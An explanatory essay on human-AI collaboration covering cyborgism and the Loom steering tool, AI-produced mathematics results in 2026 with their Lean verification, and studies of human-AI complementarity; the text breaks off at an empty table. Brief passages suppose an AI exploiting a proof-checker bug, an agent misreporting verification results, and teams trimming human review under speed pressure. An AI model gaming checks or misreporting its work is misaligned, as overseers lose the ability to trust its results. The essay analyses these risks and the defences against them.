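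Kees and Janus's argument starts from base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next piece of text. In 2023 these made poor research assistants because they did not reliably pursue a goal, lost track of long documents, had little information about the present, and produced erratic output. A dangerous agent would need all of these weaknesses fixed too, so fixing them to get a better assistant would also help build the agent. Kees and Janus added that automated researchers would not be of much use until the fixes were nearly complete, which would leave little time to benefit from their work before the danger arrived.

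They applied the same reasoning to an AI that only answers questions. To answer well, it must try to find the right answer, break the question into parts, keep track of them and know about the world. The skills do overlap, but that isn't enough to support the conclusion about danger, because two systems with the same skills can have different goals and different access to the outside world. If large companies had commercial reasons to do the repairs anyway, refusing to do them would also have delayed agents very little.

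The alternative was to leave the models as they were and have a person supply the missing direction and coherence. Kees and Janus described a base model as a simulator. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model can continue a physics paper, a quarrel or a piece of nonsense. On their account, it never makes a prediction less accurate to bring about a later result, so it has no goal of its own with which to steer the text.

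On this view, the weaknesses are useful. Erratic output is easy to redirect, and the best of many varied attempts may be very good. A model that has only the current text to work from can approach a problem afresh where a person would be stuck. Kees and Janus opposed further training on human ratings for this kind of work, because such training narrows the range of what a model will write and gradually makes the model more goal-directed.

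### Steering with Loom

Their main example of a suitable tool was Loom, which Janus built after getting direct access to the language model GPT-3. Loom displays text as a branching tree. The user starts with a passage, asks for several continuations, picks one and asks for several more from there. They can drop a branch that contains a mistake, return to any earlier point or edit the text by hand. The tree also shows what the model tends to write in a given context, which helps the user learn to direct it.

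Janus usually chose again after no more than a paragraph, sometimes from fewer than five continuations and sometimes from 100. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300. Janus wrote very little of this by hand and steered mostly by selecting. Selection can steer the text a lot, because a user who chooses one of eight continuations ten times in a row reads only 80 passages but picks one of 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible paths.

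There is little evidence that this helped alignment research. Kees and Janus acknowledged that the case for it was mostly anecdotal, and Janus reported that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" because it was too weak. Janus claimed to have benefited indirectly, by learning how such systems behave over long hours with the model. In 2020 Janus was already writing about prompting models to reason step by step, two years before the technique became widely known. Janus argued from this that cyborgs are the most powerful human overseers, because they understand their models well enough to notice when one behaves unexpectedly. That is plausible for strange behaviour, but nobody measured how many of a model's ordinary errors such a user would catch.

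### Whether only the person steers

Kees and Janus argued that the person controls a cyborg in an unusually strong sense, being "the only one steering". If the model has no goals, the only goals in the team are the person's. An agent, by contrast, brings preferences that its users cannot see and that can influence the thinking at every step.

The argument's weak point is its inference that a model without goals has no influence. A person using Loom chooses among continuations the model has produced, and may never see the one they would have wanted. If a useful idea has probability p of appearing in any one continuation, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An idea with a 1% chance appears about 5% of the time in five attempts and 63% of the time in 100. An idea with a 0.01% chance appears only about 1% of the time in 100 attempts. The user can write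 the idea in, but only if they have already thought of it.

The same arithmetic applies to errors. Suppose one continuation in 20 contains a mistake so convincing that the user would prefer it to any sound alternative. The risk of accepting such a mistake is 5% with one attempt and 64% with 20. Generating more options gives the user more control over direction but also makes a persuasive error more likely to appear, so the facts have to be checked by some means other than the user's choice among continuations.

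Janus's account of how Loom began shows how hard it is to separate the person's contribution from the model's. Before Loom existed, Janus was using GPT-3 to write fiction, and a character mentioned a "Loom of Time". Janus steered the story towards an explanation, and in one branch the model wrote an operating manual for a tool that wove together branching histories. Janus had already built a simpler interface and felt that the manual put a half-formed idea into words, but had not anticipated the story's premises or that there would be a manual. Janus picked the direction and recognized the value of the result, while much of the content came from the model.

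Several readers pressed this point in the comments. One wrote that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control over the cyborg they become part of. Another thought that a failure would look less like a struggle between person and machine and more like the pair taking on goals that neither had before. A third, who supported the proposal, said that the person does much of the steering, but that this claim is false without qualification because the model also shapes the path and can simulate characters who pursue goals.

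These tools can also affect the people who use them. One user described feeling no barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned about lost sleep and spirals of negative thinking. Someone who designs such interfaces replied that seeing several continuations at once weakens the effect, because each one then looks arbitrary. This may protect users against emotional attachment, but it does less to prevent a slow drift in what they find interesting or obvious, which would change the preferences they are supposed to use to steer the model.

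Kees and Janus acknowledged a significant risk of building systems in which the person is not the source of agency, and admitted that agency was too poorly understood to rule this out. They proposed to formalize the concept and to give users more information, such as how quickly a model settled on a prediction and which earlier text it drew on. Until someone formalizes agency, users will largely have to judge for themselves whether they are still in control.

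### The person as bottleneck

Another objection concerns speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can run. If a share s of the work stays at human speed and AI does the rest k times faster, the whole job runs 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. This speedup can't exceed 1/s, however large k becomes.

Suppose a 100-hour project includes ten hours of human judgment. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 hours and the whole project takes 10.9, which is about 9.2 times faster than before. Even if the AI's part took no time, the ten human hours would remain, so the project could never run more than ten times faster.

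| Share of work at human speed | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The 15% row matches Licklider's record of how he spent his time. If a computer had done all his preparatory work instantly, he would have worked at most 6.7 times faster.

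A commenter on *Cyborgism* used Amdahl's law to argue that agents would outcompete people who steer, and doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50%. The speedup would be capped at 50% if, for example, two thirds of research had to stay at human speed. Someone conceded in reply that full AI agency would eventually win, but said nobody knew how far human-steered work could go first. Another commenter pointed out that the limit also applies to harm, since a misaligned cyborg can't improve itself faster than its human part allows.

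Kees and Janus had a better answer in the original post. They agreed that doing existing kinds of research faster would have limited benefit, and hoped instead for kinds of thinking that people could not do before. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, so it doesn't limit the value of an idea that nobody would otherwise have had. But Kees and Janus gave no clear example of such an idea in alignment research, and a person would still have to recognize and test any that emerged.

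The law's more worrying implication for oversight is that as the AI improves, a team under pressure gains more by shortening human review, whether or not that review catches errors. In the 100-hour project, the person accounts for ten of the remaining 10.9 hours, so making the AI even faster can save less than one hour. Cutting human judgment from ten hours to one reduces the total to 1.9 hours, which makes the project almost six times faster again.

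### Tools that also speed up capabilities research

Kees and Janus worried most that the same tools could help capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. In 2023, alignment research was wordier and more philosophical, while capabilities research relied more on quick experiments, so a tool for exploring ideas might have helped alignment more. Kees and Janus did not rely on this difference. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and products that worked without setup, then keeping tools secret or restricting access, and abandoning the project if the risk grew too large. They also recognized that such barriers probably work best when the tools do little to speed up research.

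The tools could also turn into agents. Kees and Janus compared this to improving a missile. Better aim before launch helps up to a point, but wind and vibration limit the missile's accuracy unless a computer corrects its course in flight. Each steering decision handed to the machine makes it more useful and more like an agent. A record of Loom sessions contains thousands of examples of which continuation a skilled person preferred, and these could be used to train a model to make the choices itself. Kees and Janus warned against automating the person in this way. Yet their own longer-term plans included training models on data from cyborgs at work, with only a note that this could become capabilities research if done carelessly.

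### After the models became agents

Kees and Janus were right about where development was heading. Since 2023 the leading companies have trained their models to pursue goals, use tools, look up current information and stay on course through long tasks. *Cyborgism* advised against these changes. Training still begins with a base model, but these companies generally offer the public a version that has been trained much further. A researcher can still use Loom with an openly available base model, but that model will be weaker than the best agents.

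The argument that only the person steers does not apply to those agents. An agent's training has already shaped its proposals towards some goal. If that goal differs slightly from the person's, every proposal may be biased in the same direction, and choosing the best one will not reveal the bias. The person may still be an effective check, but only under the same conditions as in any other human-AI team.

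The practical case for cyborgism has also weakened. It was appealing in 2023 partly because models performed so badly as autonomous researchers, but agents have since contributed to important research, particularly in mathematics. A researcher who declines to use agents therefore gives up far more now than in 2023, though this progress doesn't refute the warning that useful agents and dangerous ones would arrive close together.

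Support for amplification continues in other forms. On LessWrong, the forum where *Cyborgism* appeared, a post about AI for human reasoning still linked to it in February 2026. Rosenberg's 2025 proposal is less affected by the change in models than *Cyborgism* is, because it never required AI without goals. In his baseball experiment, each subgroup had five people and two agents, and an agent's suggestion was supposed to spread only if it won support in the discussion. This protects human values only if people can tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

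In 2026, Xu and colleagues made the narrower argument that judgments about human intentions need grounding in people. That argument does not depend on the person making the team more capable overall.

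## Mathematical research with AI in 2026

In 2026, AI agents made some of their most important research contributions in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Three of these results, published between August and November, came from models built by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Human involvement in these three ranged from typing encouragement to choosing the approach.

### Encouragement from a non-mathematician

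The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where its value is zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter here lie on one vertical line, the critical line. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

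Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are other instances of Claude working on parts of the task. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

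Sumner chose the problem, but Claude chose the method and the question it eventually answered. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude soon gave up on settling the hypothesis and turned to the share of zeros on the line. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery had introduced techniques for studying the zeros that assumed the hypothesis was true, and other mathematicians had recently found ways to use them without that assumption. Claude combined this work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. It built a quadratic form, an expression made of squares and products of variables, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. Claude then used averages calculated from the primes to find a minimum share of zeros on the line.

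Some of the decisions were another step removed from any person. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one subagent's work over three and a half hours. The Claude instance in charge, not Sumner, had told it to develop a particular idea for limiting the number of zeros off the line. The subagent found that the idea did not work, then turned the same mathematical object around and got a result in a way its instructions had not suggested. The transcript leaves out the model's thinking, so it shows what the subagent tried more clearly than why.

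Claude had its subagents look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for an earlier proof and prove the result again from scratch. It also recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper at short notice. Another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a version that a computer could check.

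The paper names Claude as its author. The revised version, Claude (2026), describes the argument and its verification as "the author's", while Alpöge and Furman supplied an independent derivation and take responsibility for communicating the result. Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation", which sounds like a larger role than the one Anthropic describes. Anthropic also published detailed transcripts, so readers can judge for themselves.

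### A finished proof for specialists to rewrite

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A well-known method takes a number of steps proportional to n², and computer scientists conjectured that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the corresponding conjecture put its exponent at 3. In a draft written about two years earlier and included in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), one of the bloggers called both conjectures widely believed and agreed with them.

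Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved both conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, giving methods with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps even with no extra overhead. The result matters because researchers had used the conjectures to argue that many other problems have no faster solution either. Around 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to each, according to Computational Complexity.

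An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Anthropic then gave to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. The proof rederived results it could have cited, used unnecessary algebra and left out much of the earlier literature, and its method relied on random choices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams removed the randomness, added citations and rewrote the argument so that non-specialists could follow it. They also extended it to a harder version of the problem, in which the questions arrive one at a time. Because they joined only after the proof existed, their work does not show who at Anthropic chose the problem or how much prompting the model needed.

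### Alpöge and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which goes further than the August result by putting all the nontrivial zeros on the critical line. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem. He "guided us to the right situation" in the real problem, and from there Claude increasingly took the lead.

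Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. Sergei Stepanov's older proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis depends on multiplicity, and it is hard to find an equivalent among the whole numbers. The toy setting suggested imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

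Commentators disagree about how much Levent Alpöge contributed to the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found it without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes Alpöge's part as "judicious and patient prompting". Alpöge's own account falls between these views. He chose the starting point, which may have been the hardest choice, but he doesn't claim to have led the later steps. He also works for the company whose model he was praising. His timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the proof also drew on work from outside the partnership.

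| | August: share of zeros | October: 3SUM and shortest paths | November: Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Sumner chose the hypothesis, Claude the narrower question | Unclear | Alpöge |
| Approach | Claude | Anthropic's internal model | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude |
| Steps | Claude and its subagents | Anthropic's internal model | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude well ahead by the end |
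| Checks | Subagents, four mathematicians and a proof checker | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Several proof checkers, with people confirming the statement |

The human share of the work did not shrink steadily as the models improved. The most famous of the three problems was solved last, and a person did more to find its solution than Sumner had done in August.

### What Lean checks

The November proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Kai Williams (2026) says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Nobody can read it all, and Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper with it.

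With Lean, no one has to read a whole proof to check that its steps are valid. The author of a proof writes every definition and step in code, and a program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that such proofs used to be extremely laborious. The computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI generated a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

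The kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made a statement trivially true would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass.

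Buzzard therefore first asks of any AI-written proof whether the formal statement matches the informal one. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

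Checking a statement can itself be a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Checking them is less work than reading the proof, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully.

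The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces its statement, which is a couple of lines long. It requires every zero to have real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and excludes the point 1, where the function has no ordinary value. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported that this statement was in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof.

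### How people tested the proof

An AI that has learned to satisfy a checker by any available means might exploit a fault in the checker. Lean's developers reported such a fault in 2026, a bug that affected the soundness of Lean's kernel. AI-written code can also do harm while it runs. Buzzard put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because the code could in theory have deleted files.

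The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers dealt with these risks within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The export contains no code that can run, so nothing hidden in the original could interfere with the later tests. Two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

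Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the tests using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a version of Claude helped check a proof that Claude had largely written. Its job was to run other people's checkers. The overlap would have been a serious weakness if Claude had been judging the mathematics itself. Sutherland also published the files and commands, so anyone who suspects the agent of misreporting a result can run the test without it. One checker takes under four minutes to check the whole proof on a large machine.

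This is an effective check on whether the theorem is true, and it depends little on anyone having taken part in the discovery. Sumner could not have spotted a false step in the August proof. Alpöge is an expert, but his word would not have been enough for a proof this long, particularly the part where Claude outpaced him. The checkers would have rejected an invalid step no matter who proposed it or whether a person was steering at the time, as Kees and Janus wanted. People contributed to the oversight mainly by agreeing beforehand on the statement of the hypothesis and by building several independent ways to test a proof of it.

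Alman and Vassilevska Williams received the October result as a proof for people to read. The older kind of review worked there because a specialist could understand the argument and shorten it, which would not have been feasible for 17 million lines.

People still have to check whether a result is new and whether a paper credits the right predecessors, which took separate work in August and October, because Lean tests neither. Lean also doesn't explain the proof. KIberblick noted two days after the announcement that nobody yet understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. And Lean checks only the finished proof. In August the subagents ran 2,400 commands on a computer, and a valid theorem is no evidence that they were all harmless.

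### An enzyme without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the discovery of an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. By October there was a dispute over how much of the discovery was due to people. A computer can compare a DNA sequence with known ones, but establishing what an enzyme does requires laboratory experiments, and even those would not show whose idea led to the discovery.

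The disagreement between Marcus and Häggström is also about credit, and checking a proof in Lean can't settle it. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be equally valid whoever got the credit. In biology, credit is harder to separate from correctness. Until experiments are complete, other scientists have to rely partly on the judgment of whoever selected and interpreted the evidence, so it matters whether that was a person, a model or both. Only records of the work, such as prompts, drafts and earlier notes, can show which it was.

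### Whether the AI needed the person

All three mathematical teams did better than people had done alone, since their results were new. But this doesn't show complementarity, because nobody tested the same model without the person.

In August Claude failed on its first attempt and succeeded after Sumner told it to try again. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. But the second attempt also went much deeper, so the extra computing may have made the difference. Even if the encouragement was essential, a short script could have sent the same message.

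The October result offers better evidence because of an experiment Vassilevska Williams ran afterwards. Since 2019 Vassilevska Williams had believed that a related group of conjectures was false and had an approach for refuting them. A doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, tried the approach with several tensors, the algebraic patterns behind fast matrix multiplication methods. None worked, and Akmal's notes lay untouched from March 2023. Anthropic's model succeeded with the same approach and a tensor from a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith.

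Vassilevska Williams gave the notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper containing the conjectures to two other Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and told them not to use the internet. Each refuted the conjectures in less than half an hour. With one more prompt, each found the algorithm that refutes the 3SUM and shortest-paths conjectures. Without the notes, each model failed to refute the related conjectures in all three attempts. If the notes had made no difference, the chance that the two successful runs out of eight would be the two with notes would have been 1 in 28.

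Akmal's notes and a Claude model therefore achieved together what neither had achieved alone, making this the closest of these cases to complementarity. But the comparison is small and benefits from hindsight. Vassilevska Williams already knew that Coppersmith's paper held the right tensor and pointed the models to it, whereas in 2023 somebody would have had to think of trying it. The stronger internal model had also apparently found the approach without the notes, so the human idea one model needed may have been unnecessary for a slightly better one. Kulveit and Hadshar would expect this near the end of a cyborg period.

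Someone could give Alpöge's version of Claude only the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, with the same amount of computing and no access to anything published since. A success would refute Marcus, but a failure would prove much less, because even a model that finds the proof in one run out of ten will usually fail on a single try.

A more informative test would use many unsolved problems. Google DeepMind keeps a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, so Lean's proof checker could score the results. Researchers could randomly assign each problem to the model alone or to the model with automatic encouragement, a non-mathematician, or a specialist, and give every group the same computing budget. They would also need to record the specialist's hours and test whether spending the cost of those hours on more computing would solve as many problems.

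## The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Hardly anyone in mathematics has tested the same model with and without a person, but researchers have often made that comparison on smaller tasks. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results in a meta-analysis. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that gave scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which supplied 370 comparisons because many had several conditions or measures.

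The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code, so their raw scores can't be meaningfully averaged. Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores (a measure of how widely they vary). It also includes a correction for small samples. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the team scores 5 points above the baseline, g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

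### Results by task and by who was stronger

On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. The same teams did better than people alone by a g of 0.64, or 6.4 points, so they showed augmentation but not complementarity.

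| Comparisons | Number | Team against the better part | Team against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI stronger than the person | 249 | −0.53 | +0.73 |
| Person stronger than the AI | 121 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

The effect of combining a person with an AI depended most on which was stronger alone. Teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. The AI was stronger in about two thirds of the comparisons, which pulled the overall average effect below zero.

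In decision tasks, people chose among fixed options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since there were only 34 comparisons, but the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with routine filling-in that the AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. More than 95% of the systems worked this way, so the meta-analysis is mostly about centaurs.

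Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists told an AI which features of a patient's movement mattered before it made its assessment. Together they reached 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI predicted which images it would classify better than a person and handed over the rest. The team scored 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results were slightly worse than what people wrote themselves. The average gain was 0.22, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

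The overall average is a poor guide to any single case because nearly all the variation between comparisons (97.7%) reflected real differences rather than sampling error. Among 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy, teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44%. Choosing the better of the two after seeing their scores also biases the comparison slightly against teams, because luck may have raised the higher score. Like any total score, the pooled results don't show how many of the AI's errors people caught or how serious those errors were.

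### Hotel reviews and birds

Two of the tasks in the meta-analysis come from the same study, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Among other things, it asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and drew on the same pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

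| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Team | 69% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the team did 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI. On the birds, it beat people alone by nine points and the AI by 17.

These accuracies don't show how often the person and the AI were wrong about the same item. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would have been right on 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds. If the team also kept every answer that both had right, it had to choose the right answer in 69% of those split cases to beat the AI on reviews, and it did so in 60%. To beat the person on birds, it had to choose correctly in 61% and did so in 86%. The target was only a little lower for birds, but people were much better at telling whose answer to use.

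Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on themselves. The calculation fits that idea, but two tasks can't establish it, and a wrong label on a bird may be easier to spot than an error in the other task. Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions of how the AI performed on particular types of item could help participants spot its failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

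### When a combining rule can win

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what a team must do to beat both parts. For each yes-or-no case, they record whether the person's own judgment H, the AI's answer A and the final answer F were right. Suppose the team keeps any answer on which the person and the AI agree. It then beats the AI alone if and only if

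P(H right, A wrong, F right) > P(H wrong, A right, F wrong),

and it beats the person alone if and only if

P(H wrong, A right, F right) > P(H right, A wrong, F wrong).

For the team to outperform both parts, people must correct the AI more often than they wrongly overrule it, and the AI must correct people more often than it misleads them. These conditions come from subtracting each part's accuracy from the team's, which cancels out the cases where both are right or both are wrong. Testing them requires a known right answer and a record of the person's judgment before they see the AI's. Campagner and colleagues also define a baseline setting with stronger assumptions, in which both parts do better than chance and their judgments are independent given the true answer. The two conditions hold without that independence.

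A rule such as "trust the AI, because it is right 80% of the time" generally can't meet both conditions. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and others showing that a rule for combining judgments needs more than the overall accuracy of each part. It also needs information about the particular case that indicates whether the human or the AI is right.

Shared errors make it harder for a team to outperform both of its parts. In the earlier example, where the AI was 80% accurate, the team had to settle more than 67% of the disagreements correctly. Suppose the person and the AI made more of the same mistakes, but neither became more accurate. If the opportunity fell from 10% to 5%, the threshold would rise to 75%. At 2%, it would be 86%.

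*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result for an AI that gradually improves. Complementarity is possible only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. The more the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the narrower the range between those two points. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), current models don't naturally meet the conditions for complementarity on several sets of forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make a model's errors differ from people's had little effect.

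According to a theorem in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), no rule that combines the human's and the AI's answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two once the correlation between their errors reaches a threshold ρ*. The theorem assumes that the evidence reaching each of them follows a normal distribution with the same spread, and that confidence reflects that evidence. It does not cover discussions that produce new answers.

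For two parts with the same accuracy a, Guo and colleagues' formula for the correlation threshold becomes ρ* ≈ a²/(1 − a). They say it is exact only near chance, where a and the threshold are both 0.5. By 62% accuracy the formula exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, so it no longer rules anything out. They give an example with 80% accuracy and a threshold of 0.8, but the formula gives 3.2. The theorem therefore can't show how much correlation a team of competent judges can tolerate, whereas Campagner and colleagues' inequalities apply at any accuracy.

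Larger groups also have a limit. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a chain of people and AI systems that only passes on one of its members' answers can't exceed the group's oracle ceiling, whatever order the members work in.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People are often poor at the case-by-case judgment these conditions require. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this judgment in a fact-checking experiment in July 2024 (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025). They asked 1,501 people each to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement, they showed a probability that it was true, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model. They had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could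 search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, someone who follows the AI will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), and a perfectly rational judge would never do worse than that. Participants did better than this when the AI was unsure. At x = 0.5 they judged 62% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% they would have got by following the AI. But when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had followed it. The gains and losses almost cancelled out, so participants were right 73.5% of the time overall and the AI 73.3%.

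Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. They still followed the AI too little, although one would expect people who check less to rely on it more.

The main reason was that people were overconfident in their own judgment. They gave roughly the right weight to the AI's probability and far too much to their own impression, especially when they had looked nothing up. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The drop in effort did little to reduce the quality of people's own information. In an earlier study, by contrast, radiologists judged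 their own abilities well but distrusted the AI.

In both experiments, people gave the wrong weight to the evidence they had. Skitka's students neglected reliable gauges and followed their aid too readily, while the fact-checkers trusted their own weak evidence too much.

Agarwal and colleagues call V a "sufficient statistic" because it is all a designer needs to know about people to predict how accurate an arrangement will be. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown. In a second experiment, in September 2024, the predictions for five arrangements were correct to within about two points.

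| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough signals from the AI | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

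The best arrangement beat both people alone and the AI alone, but almost all of the gain came from dividing the statements between them. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added 0.2 points, which could be chance. The best possible statistical rule for combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities would have reached 75.3%, so a better way of combining them could have added very little.

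### Explanations and feedback

The 2024 meta-analysis found no benefit from giving people an explanation of the AI's answer to help them judge it. Teams scored 0.25 below the better part when they had explanations and 0.21 below it when they did not. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

A plausible explanation may simply make people more willing to accept the AI's advice, right or wrong. In the earlier example, where the person scores 70 and the AI 80, suppose the person accepts the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements. The team scores 76 and corrects four of the AI's errors. If explanations raise acceptance to 80%, whether the AI is right or wrong, the team scores 78 but corrects only two. Raising acceptance this way can bring the team up to the AI's 80 but never above it, and the team corrects fewer of the AI's errors as its score rises.

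Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 studies. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, had no practice and never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. Berger and colleagues then estimated how the team performed compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, with and without feedback.

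| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
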